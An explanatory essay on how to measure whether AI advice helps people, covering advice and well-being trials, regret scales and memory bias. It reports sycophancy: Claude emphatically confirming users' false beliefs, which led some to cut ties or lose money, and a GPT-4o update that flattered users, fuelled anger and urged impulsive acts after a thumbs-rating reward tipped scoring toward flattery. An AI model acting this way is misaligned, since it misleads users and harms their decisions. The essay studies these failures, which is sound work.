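Averaging over many similar decisions reduces the effect of luck. If people rated the traveller's advice as they rated the physicians in the 2023 replication, 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an adviser who succeeded 90% of the time would average 1.67, and one who succeeded 80% would average 1.54. Luck can change a single rating by 1.36 points, ten times the difference between those averages, but over enough people the better adviser will have the higher average. With random assignment, outcome bias mostly adds noise to a comparison between two assistants,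 and researchers can avoid that noise by counting caught flights instead of asking for ratings. To compare success rates of 90% and 80%, they would need only 196 travellers per group, by the same formula that gave 24,400 patients per group for the Nairobi clinics.

Ratings are less reliable for comparing an assistant with a human adviser. If both fail in 10% of cases, but people take 3 points off the assistant's rating for a failure and 2 off the human's, the assistant will average 0.1 points lower however many people take part. Counting results avoids this problem too, provided that both advisers get equally hard cases.

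Average outcomes are least useful for detecting rare disasters. If advice kills one person in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 people to follow it will die, and they may well give it excellent ratings. A pharmacist who reads the advice may notice a dangerous dose at once, so expert graders are still needed even when there is plenty of outcome data.

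## Well-being scales in a trial of personal advice from GPT-4o

Much of the advice people ask for doesn't lead to a result as easy to count as a missed flight. If someone asks whether to confront her manager or forgive her brother, an outsider may never be able to tell whether the advice worked. Researchers can instead use a well-being scale, a tested questionnaire that scores answers about mood, symptoms or life satisfaction. Its questions don't mention the assistant, so they don't prompt the user to praise it.

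*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for the UK government's AI Security Institute that used scales of this kind. People usually followed the advice, but it didn't improve their well-being more than a chat about hobbies did.

### Talking about a problem or a hobby

In July 2025 the researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, through Prolific. Participants chose one area (health, careers or relationships), answered questions about it, and then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

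The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o helped with a personal problem, and the conditions covered every combination of three settings: whether its instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific advice, and whether it had access to the person's details and earlier answers. In the ninth, 256 people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

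The hobby group is an active control. Both groups spent the same time with the same model and answered the same questionnaires, so the pleasure of chatting to an AI can't explain a difference between them. But the advice group both thought about a problem and received advice on it, so if that group felt worse afterwards, dwelling on the problem might be the cause. A group that described a problem to GPT-4o without getting advice could have separated the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking about the problem.

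The hobby group also received some advice, about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. The trial therefore compared advice about a problem with lighter advice about a hobby, and every participant used a chatbot.

A second model checked GPT-4o's replies and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply, so the results apply to a somewhat safer assistant than the public was using.

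About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later. If the first session took an hour and the second half an hour, paying participants cost about £47,000. That is much more than the shopping experiment cost but less than METR paid its 16 developers.

### Turning 90 answers into one score

Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and at the follow-up. The questions covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, social life, feelings about work and current mood. Luettgau and colleagues combined 90 of them into one score by factor analysis, which assumes that:

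answer to a question = loading × general well-being + everything specific to that question

General well-being can't be observed directly, so the method infers it from correlations between answers. For example, people who say they are cheerful also tend to say they are calm and get on with others. The method finds the loadings that best reproduce these correlations, and a question with a higher loading counts for more in the final score. The researchers calculated the loadings from the first set of answers and used them for all three sets, so the score had the same meaning throughout.

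A single score allows a single main test, which reduces the risk of false alarms. But the weights reflect which answers go together, which may not match what a person cares about. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for cheerfulness, 0.6 for calm and 0.3 for satisfaction with work. After getting advice about her job, a woman rates her satisfaction with work two points higher and her cheerfulness one point lower. Her score changes by 0.3 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2, so she counts as slightly worse off, although the problem she asked about has improved.

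The single factor explained 27.3% of the variation in answers, so the score leaves out most of what people said about particular parts of their lives. The total can still be very reliable, because the variation specific to each of the 90 questions largely cancels out.

### High compliance and no lasting difference

The table compares everyone who received personal advice with the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues don't give the units of the well-being score, but such scores usually have a standard deviation of about 1.

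| | Advice minus hobby | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had followed advice | +16 percentage points (75.6% against 59.5%) | 10 to 22 |
| Change in well-being straight after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Change in well-being after 2–3 weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |

The paper's abstract describes the first well-being result as a temporary reduction caused by personal advice, but its discussion describes it as a temporary boost from talking about hobbies. The difference between the two groups fits either description, and telling them apart would have required a third group that didn't chat at all.

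The immediate result also deserves some caution, because the standard depression and anxiety questions ask about the past two weeks, which a 20-minute conversation can't change. If people's answers change straight after a chat, their present mood is probably affecting how they remember those weeks.

The follow-up result is more informative. It makes a lasting advantage of more than about 0.04 standard deviations over the hobby chat unlikely. The trial could be this precise because people's scores were so stable, with a correlation of at least 0.89 between any two sets of answers. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 each time:

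standard deviation of the change = √(2 × (1 − correlation)) = √(2 × 0.11) = 0.47

By comparing changes, the researchers removed about half of the noise they would have faced had they measured well-being only at the end.

Of the three settings, only GPT-4o's access to personal details had an effect. It raised the share of people who said they followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at follow-up by 0.05 (0.01 to 0.08). But even people who received personalised advice were no better off at follow-up than the hobby group.

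The trial also collected immediate ratings, such as whether people would recommend the chatbot. Luettgau and colleagues used some of these to predict who would follow the advice. People's stated intention to follow it was a good predictor, but their rating of how valuable it was to them did not detectably improve the prediction.

### When followers of hobby advice also feel better

At the follow-up, participants also gave a hindsight rating by answering the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" This seems to measure exactly what the researchers wanted to know. The table shows how people who followed the advice differed from people who didn't.

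| Followers minus non-followers | Personal advice | Hobby chat |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of whether the advice made them feel better (1 to 5) | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Change in well-being straight after the chat | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Change in well-being after 2–3 weeks | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Three-quarters of people given personal advice followed it. They said it had made them feel better, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who ignored it. The hobby column shows the same pattern, so the question couldn't isolate the value of advice about personal problems. A researcher with only the personal-advice column might have concluded that the advice worked.

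The middle row shows that people who would later follow the advice had already improved more straight after the chat, before anyone had time to act on it, so following the advice can't have caused that difference. More motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better anyway, or a good conversation may lead to both. Luettgau and colleagues warn that some participants may also report compliance and improvement because they think the researchers expect it.

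Like METR's developers, participants had to guess what would have happened without the help. The wording presupposes that they followed some advice. Participants rarely chose the two lowest ratings, which makes it harder to distinguish good advice from poor.

The advice may still have been useful. Somebody who follows a suggestion to join a choir may well feel better for it, and so may somebody who follows a suggestion to call her brother. If both kinds of advice help equally, comparing the groups will show no difference in well-being.

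### Why a scale can miss a real change

A broad scale isn't very sensitive to the effect of a single conversation. If advice about a quarrel improves a person's answers to 5 of 90 equally weighted questions by one point each, her average answer rises by only 0.06 points. On a five-question scale about the quarrel, the same change would raise her average by one point. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a trial that used a similarly narrow scale, which measured distress about a breakup. A month after one session with a chatbot designed to change how people think about their breakup, distress had fallen by 9.84 points on average, compared with 7.26 in the control group. The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the one-month analysis was exploratory and included only 173 people.

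A narrow scale about the breakup can mislead because people had discussed the breakup with the chatbot and may have learned from it what a good answer looks like. It would also miss any harm to other parts of their lives. Researchers could reasonably use both a narrow scale, to check whether the specific problem improved, and a broad one, to check whether anything else got worse.

Participants in the UK trial also discussed a problem because researchers asked them to, perhaps on a day when it wasn't troubling them. The title of a 28-day trial of daily conversations, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), suggests that this lack of choice matters. A null result among people told to seek help may therefore understate the benefit to people who seek it on their own.

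People can also change the standards by which they judge their lives. Suppose a man rates his friendships 8 out of 10. After an assistant asks him who he could call in an emergency, he starts to expect more of friends and rates them 6. His friendships are the same, but a researcher would record a loss. An assistant could also raise his score by persuading him to expect less. Random assignment doesn't remove this error, because the assistant causes the change in standards. Researchers can partly guard against it by also asking people about events, such as how often they saw a friend last week.

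The researchers had no independent evidence that participants followed the advice as they said they did. If a fifth of the people who ignored it claimed to have followed it, the true rates would be about 70% for personal advice and 49% for hobby advice, instead of the reported 75.6% and 59.5%. People who had confided a problem may have felt more pressure to say yes, in which case the true difference could be smaller than the reported one. Receipts, calendar entries or a friend's account could help verify some kinds of advice-following, but collecting them would reduce participants' privacy.

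### Averages and individual harm

The upper end of the follow-up interval is a mean gain of 0.04 standard deviations, which could result from one person in 25 gaining a full standard deviation and the rest gaining nothing. The average can also be near zero when a few people are seriously harmed, as in the example of the ten travellers.

Luettgau and colleagues therefore counted individuals whose symptoms got worse. They used two short questionnaires, the PHQ-2 for depression and the GAD-2 for anxiety. Each is scored from 0 to 6, and a score of 3 or more suggests a possible clinical problem. They counted people who moved from below 3 to 3 or above, and separately those whose score rose by at least 2 points. Roughly 6–8% of people in each condition got worse by these definitions, with no detectable difference between conditions.

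The control group is essential here too. The share of people who got worse was 7% both after receiving personal advice and after talking about gardening or board games. That rate implies that about 136 of the people who returned after receiving advice got worse, and their stories alone could have made the advice look harmful.

However, the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase in harm. Only about 243 people in the hobby group came back, and at a rate of 7%, 17 of them would have got worse. If personal advice had raised the rate to 9%, 39 more people would have had worse symptoms, but a conventional test would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the increase. Splitting the participants equally between advice and hobbies would have doubled that chance to about 40%. The researchers instead divided them equally among nine conditions, which was better for comparing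 instructions than for detecting harm.

The result also doesn't cover people in crisis or those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being, but in a study that followed users without randomly assigning them.

### Six weeks with the Flourish app

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from a trial of Flourish, a phone app with a chatbot called Sunnie. During the trial, Sunnie ran on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Sunnie asks how users feel, talks with them and suggests exercises, such as writing down three good things or complimenting somebody.

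In autumn 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list. They asked students with the app to use it at least two days a week for six weeks. Students in both groups earned course credit for completing surveys, and 70% to 74% of each group answered the last one.

The table shows how average scores changed over the six weeks. The last column shows the difference between the two changes, divided by the standard deviation at the start. These figures are rough because some students missed the last survey.

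| Scale (range) | Change on waiting list | Change with app | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings (0–36) | −1.27 | +0.45 | 0.26 |
| Mindfulness (0–30) | −1.74 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| Resilience (6–30) | −0.31 | +0.64 | 0.21 |
| Belonging on campus (0–10) | +0.07 | +0.47 | 0.19 |
| Loneliness (3–9) | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| Flourishing (8–56) | −0.63 | +0.33 | 0.15 |
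| Negative feelings (0–36) | −0.50 | −0.55 | −0.01 |

The first six differences favour the app and are statistically significant. The app had no significant effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety, stress or students' confidence in their academic ability.

About three-quarters of the difference in positive feelings comes from a decline in the waiting-list group. Cachia and colleagues think the app protected its users from the strain of the semester, which is plausible because midterms and deadlines fell within the six weeks. But students on the waiting list may also have answered more gloomily because they had missed out on the app.

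The statistical evidence is modest. The researchers tested twelve main scales, and the six significant p-values all lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If the app had no effect, about 0.6 of the twelve tests would be significant on average, so six is a lot. But the scales overlap, so a cheerful mood on the day of the last survey, or a wish to be encouraging, could raise several scores at once. None of the six results would pass a strict correction for twelve tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.004.

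Students with the app also knew that they were getting the treatment. Their instructions described it as a "free, science-based well-being app", so they knew what to expect. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of feeling supported or of guessing what the researchers hoped to find. However, the students with the app didn't report less sadness or anxiety, as they presumably would have if they had only wanted to please the researchers.

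The researchers also point out that 58% of students, when asked what the app was like, spontaneously described improvements in their well-being. The UK trial gives a reason to discount this, because participants there gave equally good reports of advice about their hobbies, and the Flourish trial had no comparable group.

Self-reported use is another weak point. Students copied their activity from the app into the surveys and reported an average of 3.49 active days a week, but the averages for the three fortnights add up to about 16 days, or 2.6 a week. Only 43% met the requested minimum throughout. The main analysis doesn't depend on these figures because it included everyone, regardless of how much they used the app.

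### Who ran the Flourish trial

Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, which makes the app, and sit on its board. A third author, Julian De Freitas, advises the company and owns shares in it. The other authors, who recruited the students and collected the data, declared no conflict of interest. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code, so outsiders can check the analysis. (The UK trial isn't entirely free of commercial ties either, since two of its authors had an affiliation with Limbic AI, a mental-health technology company.)

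Flourish Science claimed in a May 2026 press release that randomized trials of its app had shown "reductions in depression and anxiety symptoms". The six-week trial found no significant reduction in either, so that claim needs support from other trials.

A trial of a different app suggests that commercial interest doesn't explain all such results. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, gave half of 1,964 distressed Mexican women access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot trained in cognitive behavioural therapy. The researchers declared no conflict of interest. Over six months, the mental health of women with access improved by 0.29 standard deviations relative to women who had to wait for it. An index of employment, hours and missed work improved by 0.10 standard deviations. The work outcomes were also self-reported, but a wish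 to please probably affects a count of missed days less than a rating of mood. Still, the control group had no app, so expectations could have contributed here too.

### Why both trials can be right

The UK trial and the Flourish trial compared AI help with different alternatives:

gain over a waiting list = effect of this particular help + effect of having any such activity + change in how people answer

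gain over an active control = effect of this particular help

The second line assumes that the control activity provides the same general benefits and expectations. Suppose an app's exercises raise well-being by 0.05 standard deviations, having something friendly to do each week adds 0.10, and eagerness to report progress adds another 0.10 to the scores. A trial with a waiting list would correctly estimate the combined effect on scores as 0.25, while one with a good active control would correctly estimate the effect of the exercises alone as 0.05.

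Whether a waiting list or an active control is the more useful comparison depends on what the user would otherwise do. A student who would otherwise spend the evening alone benefits from having any friendly activity, and a trial with an active control would leave that benefit out. The same activity may add little for someone who could talk to a friend instead. A waiting-list trial also includes any change in how people answer the questions, which is never a benefit.

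The two trials also differed in how much help people got and when its effects were measured. The UK participants had one conversation and answered questions weeks later. Flourish users had the app for six weeks, used it for roughly 5–20 minutes a week, and answered while they still had it. A small improvement that lasts a day or two would show up in the Flourish trial but not in the UK one.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some evidence for such short-lived effects. The trial compared AI that sought a relationship with the user against AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but this advantage shrank over repeated sessions. After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard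 deviations. The UK trial also compared two kinds of conversation with AI and found no lasting difference.

A trial could separate the explanations by giving one group the app, another a similar app without the exercises, and a third nothing. Flourish Science has registered two further trials, but neither has this design. Its *Longitudinal Well-Being Study* would compare the app with weekly mental-health resources that participants read and reflect on, and would follow participants for another three months. These resources are a much better control than a waiting list, but the plan is for only 200 people. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if the analysis adjusts for starting scores.

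Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing* has a planned sample of 2,500 students, which is easily enough. It would compare the app, the app used with a friend, and a referral to outside resources. But a referral gives students much less to do than a chatbot, and all the students will know which group they are in.

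## Regret and approval in conversations with Claude

A well-being scale covers so much of a person's life that it can easily miss the effect of one piece of advice. A more direct method is to find out whether the person wishes she had chosen differently. Reported regret is a statement that she does, or an act that implies it, such as returning a purchase in the shopping experiment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for reported regret in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. People often said they regretted sending messages Claude had written for them when those messages turned out badly, but people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had confirmed mostly went on believing them.

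### Beliefs, value judgments and actions

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work for Anthropic, call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation (reality distortion), makes value judgments that aren't really her own (value judgment distortion), or acts against her values (action distortion). Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland when endangered species live there. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first although she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she submits because she is short of time.

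A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm. They compare it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls his prescriptions and shapes what he understands about his own health, so she could do him serious harm, but whether she does depends on how she acts. The researchers counted harm as actual only if the transcript contained a sign of it, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

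The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models rather than people read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded about 93% of them as irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest for each kind of potential, from none to severe, and looked for signs of actual harm where the potential was at least moderate.

To measure approval, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in the conversations that Opus flagged with the share in the whole sample, which is the baseline in this table.

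| What was distorted | Signs of actual harm (main sample) | Approval where there was potential for harm | Approval where there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Value judgments | None found | Above baseline | Well below baseline |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above baseline | Well below baseline |

These tiny percentages correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations in one week's sample. Most use of Claude carries little risk of this kind. At least moderate potential for harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

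### Regretted messages and unregretted beliefs

The clearest cases of harmful actions involved messages that Claude had written or coached and users had sent to romantic interests, former partners and relatives. A machine-written summary of about 50 such cases includes phrases like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The messages often led to arguments, or to the user being rejected or blocked.

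Another summary, also of about 50 cases, describes people who came to believe that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that a romantic interest had hidden feelings for them. They thanked Claude with phrases like "you've opened my eyes". Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Some lost money or became isolated, and most still held the belief. In conversations with potential for this kind of harm, users most often asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, Claude agreed emphatically, and they built on its answer.

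The ratings show the same contrast. Approval was above the baseline when Claude made people's decisions or wrote their messages for them, but well below it when they had acted on these and things had gone wrong. A thumbs-down given at that point is closer to a hindsight rating than to immediate approval. Approval did not reverse in this way for false beliefs.

Part of this contrast, however, comes from how the researchers detected harm. The evidence that an action was harmful was often the user's regret. A man who sent a scripted message, lost a friend over it and felt fine would probably not have counted, so we should expect low ratings among the cases that did. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people regret bad messages more often than bad beliefs. Opus could judge a belief to be false whatever the user felt about it, so the belief cases are better evidence that people can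 suffer serious harm from an assistant and still approve of it.

### How influence hides regret

To regret a choice, a person has to think that the alternative would have been better:

felt regret = how good she thinks the alternative would have been − how good she thinks things are now

An assistant can change both terms by changing a user's beliefs. Suppose we score the situations of two invented users from 0 to 10. A man sends his former partner a message that Claude wrote, and she blocks him. A woman cuts off her sister after Claude wrongly confirms her suspicion that the sister is spying on her.

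| | Man who sent the message | Woman who cut off her sister |
|---|---|---|
| Situation now | 3 | 3 |
| What the alternative would really have been | 6 | 6 |
| What they think it would have been | 6 | 1 |
| Actual harm | 3 | 3 |
| Felt regret | 3 | −2 |

Both are equally worse off, but the woman is glad of what she did. The more firmly she believes the spying was real, the worse she imagines the alternative would have been and the gladder she is, though the harm stays the same. Regret is therefore least useful as a measure when the assistant has most influenced what someone believes.

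Waiting longer helps only if something corrects the belief, as happened in the invented shop. Nobody sends the woman a notice about her sister, and if her sister reacts angrily to being cut off, the woman may take that as further proof. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. These users are probably also slower to look for a second opinion, although the study didn't test this.

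A false belief can both raise a user's approval and reduce their regret. A researcher who used regret to check approval would then find that the two agree, and might conclude that users had been well served.

Value judgments may be even harder to assess this way. A man who has accepted an assistant's judgment that his wife is selfish may have nothing to regret by his new standards. Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases but don't treat this as evidence that there were none. They compare the process to how people "lose themselves" in a relationship and notice only years later.

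### What a transcript leaves out

Sharma and colleagues analyzed each conversation separately, so they could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. People who send a disastrous message may never return to tell the chatbot. If only one in ten did, the 270 conversations about harmful actions would represent 2,700 cases. For this reason, the researchers think their rates are probably lower bounds.

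A transcript also contains only the user's account of events. A user who claims that her colleagues are plotting against her may occasionally be right, and a model cannot verify this with the colleagues.

Mistakes by the classifier could make the rates too high or too low. A human labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus chose exactly the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is decent accuracy for grading potential, but the researchers had only a handful of genuine cases to check how well Opus detects actual harm. Actual harm is so rare that even a low error rate matters. If Opus wrongly reported a harmful action in one conversation in 10,000, that would produce 150 false cases, more than half of the 270. Sharma and colleagues reply that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many spurious cases while they were searching for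 real ones. This is a fair point, but a handful of examples can't rule out an error rate as low as one in 10,000. The rates could also be too low, because the screening model discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

The researchers found no genuine examples of harmful value judgments to test the classifier on. The low approval rate for those cases in the table therefore comes from a classifier they could not check, and it deserves little weight.

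The approval figures include only people who chose to click a button, and no one knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it doesn't arise just because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. But the comparison pools ratings from about a year, during which flagged conversations became more common. If ratings in general also rose over that time, flagged conversations would look more popular than the rest even if users had no preference for them in any month. For example, 60% of ratings might be positive in one month and 80% in a later month of the same size, for flagged and unflagged conversations alike. If 2% of conversations were flagged in the first month and 6% in the second, the baseline would be 70%, but flagged conversations would average 75%.

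Even if users prefer disempowering answers, training may not make them more common. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people would like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. This changed the share of disempowering answers very little. The preference model did not favor them as strongly as raw thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably select against them either.

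### The Decision Regret Scale

Sharma and colleagues could count regret only when users mentioned it, whereas medical researchers usually ask about it directly. In *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (2003), Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested a short questionnaire on four groups of patients who had made different decisions about their care. The questionnaire has become the most widely used measure of regret about medical decisions, according to *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*.

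Patients think of one decision and respond to five statements about it, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* gives the scoring rule. Researchers subtract 1 from each answer and multiply by 25 to get a score from 0 to 100. They reverse the scores for the two negative statements, so that a higher score always means more regret, and then average all five. The table shows this calculation for an imaginary patient whose operation had painful side effects.

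| Statement | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | 4 (disagree) | 100 − 75 = 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | 3 (neither) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | 2 (agree) | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| The decision was a wise one | 2 (agree) | 25 |
| **Average** | | **40** |

A score of 40 is hard to interpret by itself. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, there is no standard cutoff, but researchers commonly take a score above 25 to show considerable regret. By that convention, this patient has considerable regret about a decision he calls both right and wise. A patient who strongly agrees that the choice did her a lot of harm, but firmly stands by it on the other four statements, scores 20 (100 ÷ 5). The scale combines judgments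 of the decision with a judgment of its result, so part of the score may reflect bad luck.

People's answers to the five questions usually agree closely. Cronbach's alpha, which estimates reliability from this agreement, was between 0.81 and 0.92 in Brehaut and colleagues' four groups. But *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports an alpha of only 0.40 for a Chinese version. At that level, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations between two groups would be measured as about 0.32.

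Alpha describes answers given on one occasion, so it doesn't show whether scores drift from week to week. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* notes that the original validation didn't measure the score's stability over time. Without that information, a researcher whose patient scores 20 in March and 35 in June can't easily tell growing regret from ordinary fluctuation.

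The scale correlates only weakly with health results. In Brehaut and colleagues' groups, its correlation with patients' overall rating of their quality of life was between −0.25 and −0.27, so the two measures share about 7% of their variation. Its correlation with satisfaction with the decision was stronger, between −0.40 and −0.60. Some weakness is to be expected because a serious illness can lower someone's quality of life however well she chose. Still, a low regret score is much better evidence that a patient is content with her choice than that the choice improved her health.

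The scale would be easy to include in a study of AI advice because it takes a minute to answer and is free to use. PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, part of a catalogue of research measures, recommends waiting until people can reflect on the effects of the decision, and warns that the scale suits a single decision and not a continuing process such as a treatment plan. The scale could therefore work for someone who asked Claude whether to accept a job offer, but not for someone who has discussed her marriage with Claude every evening for months, which is closer to many of the cases that worried Sharma and colleagues.

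In a study of breast cancer surgery, Oman, Durand and colleagues (2022) found that regret was difficult to assess and that asking about it affected the patient (*Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret*). No questionnaire about regret can correct for a false belief either, so the woman who cut off her sister would strongly agree that it was the right decision and score 0 for regret.

### Memory that favours one's own choices

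Even when an assistant gives them no false information, people can feel too little regret because they remember their choices as better than they were. In *Misremembrance of Options Past*, Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000) asked students to choose between two imaginary roommates, job candidates or blind dates. In one version, 172 Princeton students read about two roommates, each with five good features, such as being considerate when others are studying, and five bad ones, such as poor table manners. Five minutes later, the students saw a list of features and had to identify each as belonging to one of the roommates or as new.

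The researchers scored how far these memories favoured the chosen roommate, counting both good features attributed to him and bad features attributed to the other. The average score was 0.44 standard deviations; it would be zero if choosing had no effect on memory. These students also tended to credit their choice with good features that hadn't appeared in either description. Averages in the other versions ranged from 0.22 to 0.35.

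Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017) reviewed this research in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* and found solid evidence that people attach features to the wrong option when tested with a list. The evidence is considerably weaker for other errors, such as forgetting the chosen option's faults or remembering its good points as better than they were. Mather and colleagues suggest that the bias may make people happier by reducing regret, but also makes it harder to learn from experience. Low regret may therefore partly reflect a memory biased in favor of the choice.

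The bias may also affect how people remember options that somebody else chose for them, depending on how they think the choice was made. *Remembering chosen and assigned options* found no such bias for options that people had merely been assigned. But Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, told some participants that an option had been picked in their best interest, based on their personality profile. Those participants' memories favoured that option, as did the memories of people who had chosen freely. People who thought the assignment was random showed no such bias. An assistant's recommendation "for someone like you" is much like an option picked from a personality profile, so users may well remember it too favourably.

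An assistant might also influence memory directly. In an experiment from Henkel and Mather's *Memory attributions for choices*, some participants received a false reminder that they had chosen an option they had rejected. Their memories then favoured the option they believed they had chosen. An assistant that stores past conversations and wrongly reminds a user what she decided could plausibly have the same effect.

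If two assistants both give personal recommendations, the bias should lower regret about equally for both, so comparing them remains fairly sound. Comparing a personal recommendation with a default that people know is arbitrary is riskier, because people remember only the recommended option too favorably. Researchers can reduce the problem by saving the original descriptions of the options and showing them again before asking about regret.

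### The option nobody tried

Even someone with a perfect memory has to guess what would have happened if she had chosen differently, and people vary in how hard they try. One item in a questionnaire described in UBC Sauder's *Regret Scale* measures whether people are curious, whenever they make a choice, about how things would have turned out otherwise. A person who never wonders about this will report little regret whether the advice was good or bad. This is mainly a problem for studies that don't randomly assign people to groups.

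Reported regret also favours advice that keeps people from learning what they missed. Suppose 100 people ask whether to apply for a demanding job, and 30 of them would get it and enjoy it. A bold assistant tells everyone to apply. Seventy are rejected, and 20 of those regret applying. A cautious assistant tells everyone not to apply, so nobody finds out who would have succeeded, and only 5 people later regret not trying. The cautious assistant produces less reported regret, although 30 people missed a job they would have enjoyed. A randomised trial of the two assistants would detect this loss only if it counted the jobs people got.

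## Return visits and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Retention is the share of users who come back to a product after a set time. Someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may stop using the assistant and may never say why, but the company can see in its server logs that she hasn't returned. OpenAI was tracking how people used ChatGPT when it tested an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and the results looked good. It withdrew the update within days of release because the new version flattered people too much.

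### Why OpenAI released the update

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in late April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory of past chats and recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score their answers, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

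To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. These numbers are invented. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and thumbs ratings have the rest, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though people rate both answers the same as before. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

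Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. None of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and their "usage patterns" with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff at OpenAI also chat with each new model, and some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions.

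The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. OpenAI says the update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. It has since promised to block a release based on staff judgments even when the A/B test looks good.

### Reports that testers came back more often

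OpenAI doesn't say which usage patterns it examined. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure inside the company by then. Four employees told them that people in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If that is right, a researcher who used return visits to check approval would have found nothing wrong, because both were higher for the new version.

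Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) similarly report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that relying on one-click feedback from users had significantly increased the number of people using ChatGPT each day. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. OpenAI's two accounts do not mention daily visits, so they do not confirm either report.

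None of this shows that most users were worse off with the update. The A/B test averaged over all its participants, while the complaints after the release came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Both groups could have been reporting their experience accurately. OpenAI withdrew the update because it judged the behaviour bad, without measuring the harm to users.

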